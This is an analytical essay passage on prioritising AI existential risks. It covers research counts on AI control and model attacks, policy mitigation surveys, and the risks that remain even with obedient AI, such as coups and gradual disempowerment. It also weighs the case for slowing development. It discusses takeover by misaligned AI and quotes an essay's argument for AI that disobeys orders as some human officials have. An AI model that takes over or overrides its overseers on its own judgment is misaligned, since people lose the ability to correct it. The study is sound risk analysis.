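The gaps look different across the whole field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, lists 22 outputs on AI control and 24 on theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs. The review started with more than 2,000 scraped links to papers, posts and organizations, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025, and kept about 700. Because it covers the whole field, these counts don't show that the three companies have filled the gaps.

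*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes among its largest entries 57 research outputs on attacks that try to provoke bad behavior in current models, and 44 on sparse coding, a technique for finding human-readable concepts inside a model. Several approaches meant for much stronger AI have far fewer, with six outputs on debate, six on brain-like AI and four on weak-to-strong generalization. The review's website also matches research agendas to core problems, linking 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values but only six to building systems that accept correction or shutdown.

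The review leaves out misuse, policy and resilience, so it covers little below the first row of the table. Each entry received only about two hours of work. One commenter reported that three titles in the entry covering their own organization's work seemed to be invented. The counts can show whether an area is large or small, but they are not reliable enough to rank areas of similar size.

### Where policy goes

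Policy documents focus more on testing, auditing and risk management than on model alignment or conflicts of interest. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Of these, 127 concerned testing and auditing, and 125 concerned risk management. Nine concerned model alignment, and eight addressed conflicts of interest, for example by letting a company's leaders put safety before profit.

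Saeri and colleagues found that many of the measures don't specify which risk they are supposed to reduce, so we can't calculate from the list how much work goes into each threat. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the list with measures that people took in real AI incidents. These show what organizations do in practice, but no incident so far has been an existential catastrophe.

A larger project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents by the risks they address. The documents come from a snapshot taken on 23 March 2026. In the pilot, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing a model.

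The most commonly covered risks include security weaknesses, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered include power centralization, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The last is close to gradual disempowerment, so two of the six routes to catastrophe are among the least covered risks.

Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to overrate documents that use governance language. That could inflate the count for "governance failure", one of the five most covered risks, but it can't easily explain why power centralization ranks so low.

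*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, reaches a similar result by another method. It scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how they handle 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific rules with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks lowest, at 0.30.

Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks. Google DeepMind's scored about the same on alignment and control and zero on economic risks. These scores are one person's, and they give a vague declaration the same weight as a binding law. The scorer argues that companies write rules for risks they already have business reasons to manage, and that no company will write binding rules against its own market power. This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with what Delaney and colleagues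 found about research.

### Why counting papers can mislead

The number of papers on a threat is a poor guide to how much people are reducing it. The shallow review estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine training that makes models behave better, but lists only 18 outputs for it. Sparse coding has more than twice as many outputs, probably from far fewer people. Companies also keep some safety work secret to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers.

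Counts also depend on how authors divide their proposals into measures. Two of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues used, one from the US standards agency and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures. California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, supplied only ten, but it could have reduced more risk than either of the longer lists because companies would have had to obey it.

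Suppose that 40 papers each lower the risk from one threat by 0.1%, for a total of about 4%, while a treaty lowers the risk from another by 10%. Someone who counted only papers would conclude that the second threat was neglected, even though its risk fell by a larger percentage.

What counts as neglected also depends on which harms someone is concerned about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that too few papers from corporate AI labs (4%) deal with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A researcher concerned only with extinction might consider most of that 4% irrelevant.

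Even so, there is evidence beyond counts that few people work on concentrated power. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong forum post, names only three organizations that work on it, along with a few scattered individuals. The author belongs to one of the organizations and so has an interest in more funding for it. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, also ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first. Experts in the Delphi study also expected ordinary mitigation to help less with power centralization than with misalignment or weapons.

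### What would remain if AI reliably obeyed

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) starts from the optimistic assumption that developers learn to build AI, even superintelligence, that follows both the words and the intent of its instructions and reports truthfully on what it has done. The essay predicts that this will happen but still warns of several dangers, including an arms race, a surveillance state, and upheaval if AI takes people's jobs faster than it benefits them.

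Obedience causes part of the problem. The essay argues that disobedient employees have been essential to protecting humanity, but that governments are unlikely to deploy AI that would disobey as they did. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. Edward Snowden and Mark Felt leaked evidence of government wrongdoing to the press.

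Other writers make the same point about ownership. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that whoever controls advanced AI essentially controls the world's productive capacity, because AI might replace human work rather than amplify it as the machines of the industrial revolution did. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the task into two phases. People first have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then still have to avoid losing their influence.

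The risks that alignment doesn't address can grow when it succeeds. Suppose misaligned AI takes over in 30 of 100 futures, and coups, war or gradual disempowerment cause a catastrophe in a tenth of the other 70, for a total of 37 catastrophes. If alignment works and nothing else changes, all 100 futures face the remaining dangers and ten end in catastrophe, a 73% reduction. If obedient AI also doubles those dangers, for instance by making coups easier, 20 end in catastrophe, and the reduction is still large but falls to 46%.

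The main reply is that obedient, truthful AI would also help people foresee and prevent these dangers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects the few people who lead in AI to be able to make a deal, partly because they would interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

A standard model from game theory shows when this works. Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points per round. If both race, each gets 1, and a rival that races while the other holds back gets 5. After any betrayal, both race forever. If the chance of another round is always d, holding back is worth it when:

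3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

This holds whenever d is at least 50%. Companies and governments that expect to deal with each other for decades should therefore be able to cooperate. But if a single betrayal could bring permanent dominance, the winner would never have to face the loser again, so the chance of another round would be close to zero and neither side would benefit from holding back.

Good advice also helps only people who ask for it and can act on it. Critics of the reply suggest that an AI under close government supervision might refuse to explain how citizens could force the government to change. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* proposes that government AI should put the constitution and other laws above the orders it receives, and that the public should be able to request records of its instructions and communications. Both proposals would help against a secret plot, as long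 as someone independent can check the systems.

The reply is most convincing for gradual disempowerment, where nearly everyone loses and would have a reason to listen to a warning. It is weaker for war, since each side may correctly believe it would gain from winning. It is weakest for coups, because the plotters already know about the danger and their victims may have worse AI or none.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes from the reply that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. The process would be slow enough for people to watch it unfold, and they would have better AI to help them respond, whereas a takeover or coup might be over before anyone could react. If this is right, the small amount of research on gradual disempowerment is partly a sensible choice. But if people wait, they might understand the problem only after losing the influence they need to fix it. Some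 modest preparation now, such as measuring how much say people still have over institutions, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Slowing development as a broad measure

Slowing AI development is one of three solutions in the table that act on all six routes. It gives people more time to deal with each route. It can also let alignment be solved before superintelligence arrives, which faster safety research alone may not do. In the earlier example, alignment needed six more years and superintelligence was five years away, so making both go ten times faster still left superintelligence first. Delaying superintelligence by two years while safety research continued would put alignment first.

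A narrow measure can still be a better choice than a broad one if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a worldwide slowdown would cut total existential risk by 30%, but a campaign for it has only a 10% chance of success, so the expected cut is 3%. If mandatory DNA screening would cut the total by 5%, and a campaign for it has a 70% chance of success, the expected cut is 3.5%. The slowdown campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success rose to 15%, because its expected cut would then be 4.5%.

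Those chances seemed to improve in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both backed slower development. Supporters consider this important because both men have a commercial interest in going fast. Some of the companies' researchers are far more worried. Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

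*Machines of Faithful Obedience* also makes part of the case for a slowdown, though it doesn't call for one. It argues that the outcome could depend heavily on how fast alignment improves relative to AI's capabilities and its use in high-stakes settings. The essay also argues that competition will lead companies to spend too little on safety, because the worst risks may take years to appear and society would bear most of the harm.

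Opponents of a pause have a strong argument that less careful rivals could overtake the companies that stop. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one. A four-month pause would give it time for safety work and keep it ahead, but during a twelve-month pause the careless company would build the first dangerous system, only six months later than the careful one would have. A voluntary pause by the leaders therefore helps only up to the length of their lead, unless the companies behind them also slow down. Agreements between countries could make longer pauses useful, but governments would need ways to check what happens in one another's data centers.

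The kind of slowdown matters too. Companies might stop releasing models to the public but keep using them internally to build better ones. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* warns against this, because internal tests can't reproduce everything that happens when millions of people use a model. Such a slowdown would also leave very few people in control of the strongest AI, so the table marks the effect of slowing on coups as disputed. The effect on gradual disempowerment is disputed because a pause in training new models would not stop companies from replacing workers with the models they already have.

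Progress might also jump when a pause ends. If companies stopped training large models for two years while their stock of chips doubled each year, they could use four times as much computing power on the day they resumed. Limiting chips as well as training would reduce this problem but would be harder to negotiate.

Finally, opponents of a slowdown point to what people lose by waiting, such as new medicines and better defenses against other threats. Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much existential risk a delay would add. His figures for threats other than unaligned AI add up to about 9% over a century, or 0.09 percentage points a year. Even if AI would end all of those threats the moment it arrived, a year's delay would lower existential risk overall if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to just under 9.91%. The required reduction is small, which favors supporters of a slowdown, as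 long as the delay doesn't put a more reckless developer in the lead. This comparison leaves out people who would die that year of diseases AI might have cured, and someone who gives those deaths enough weight could accept these numbers and still oppose a slowdown.
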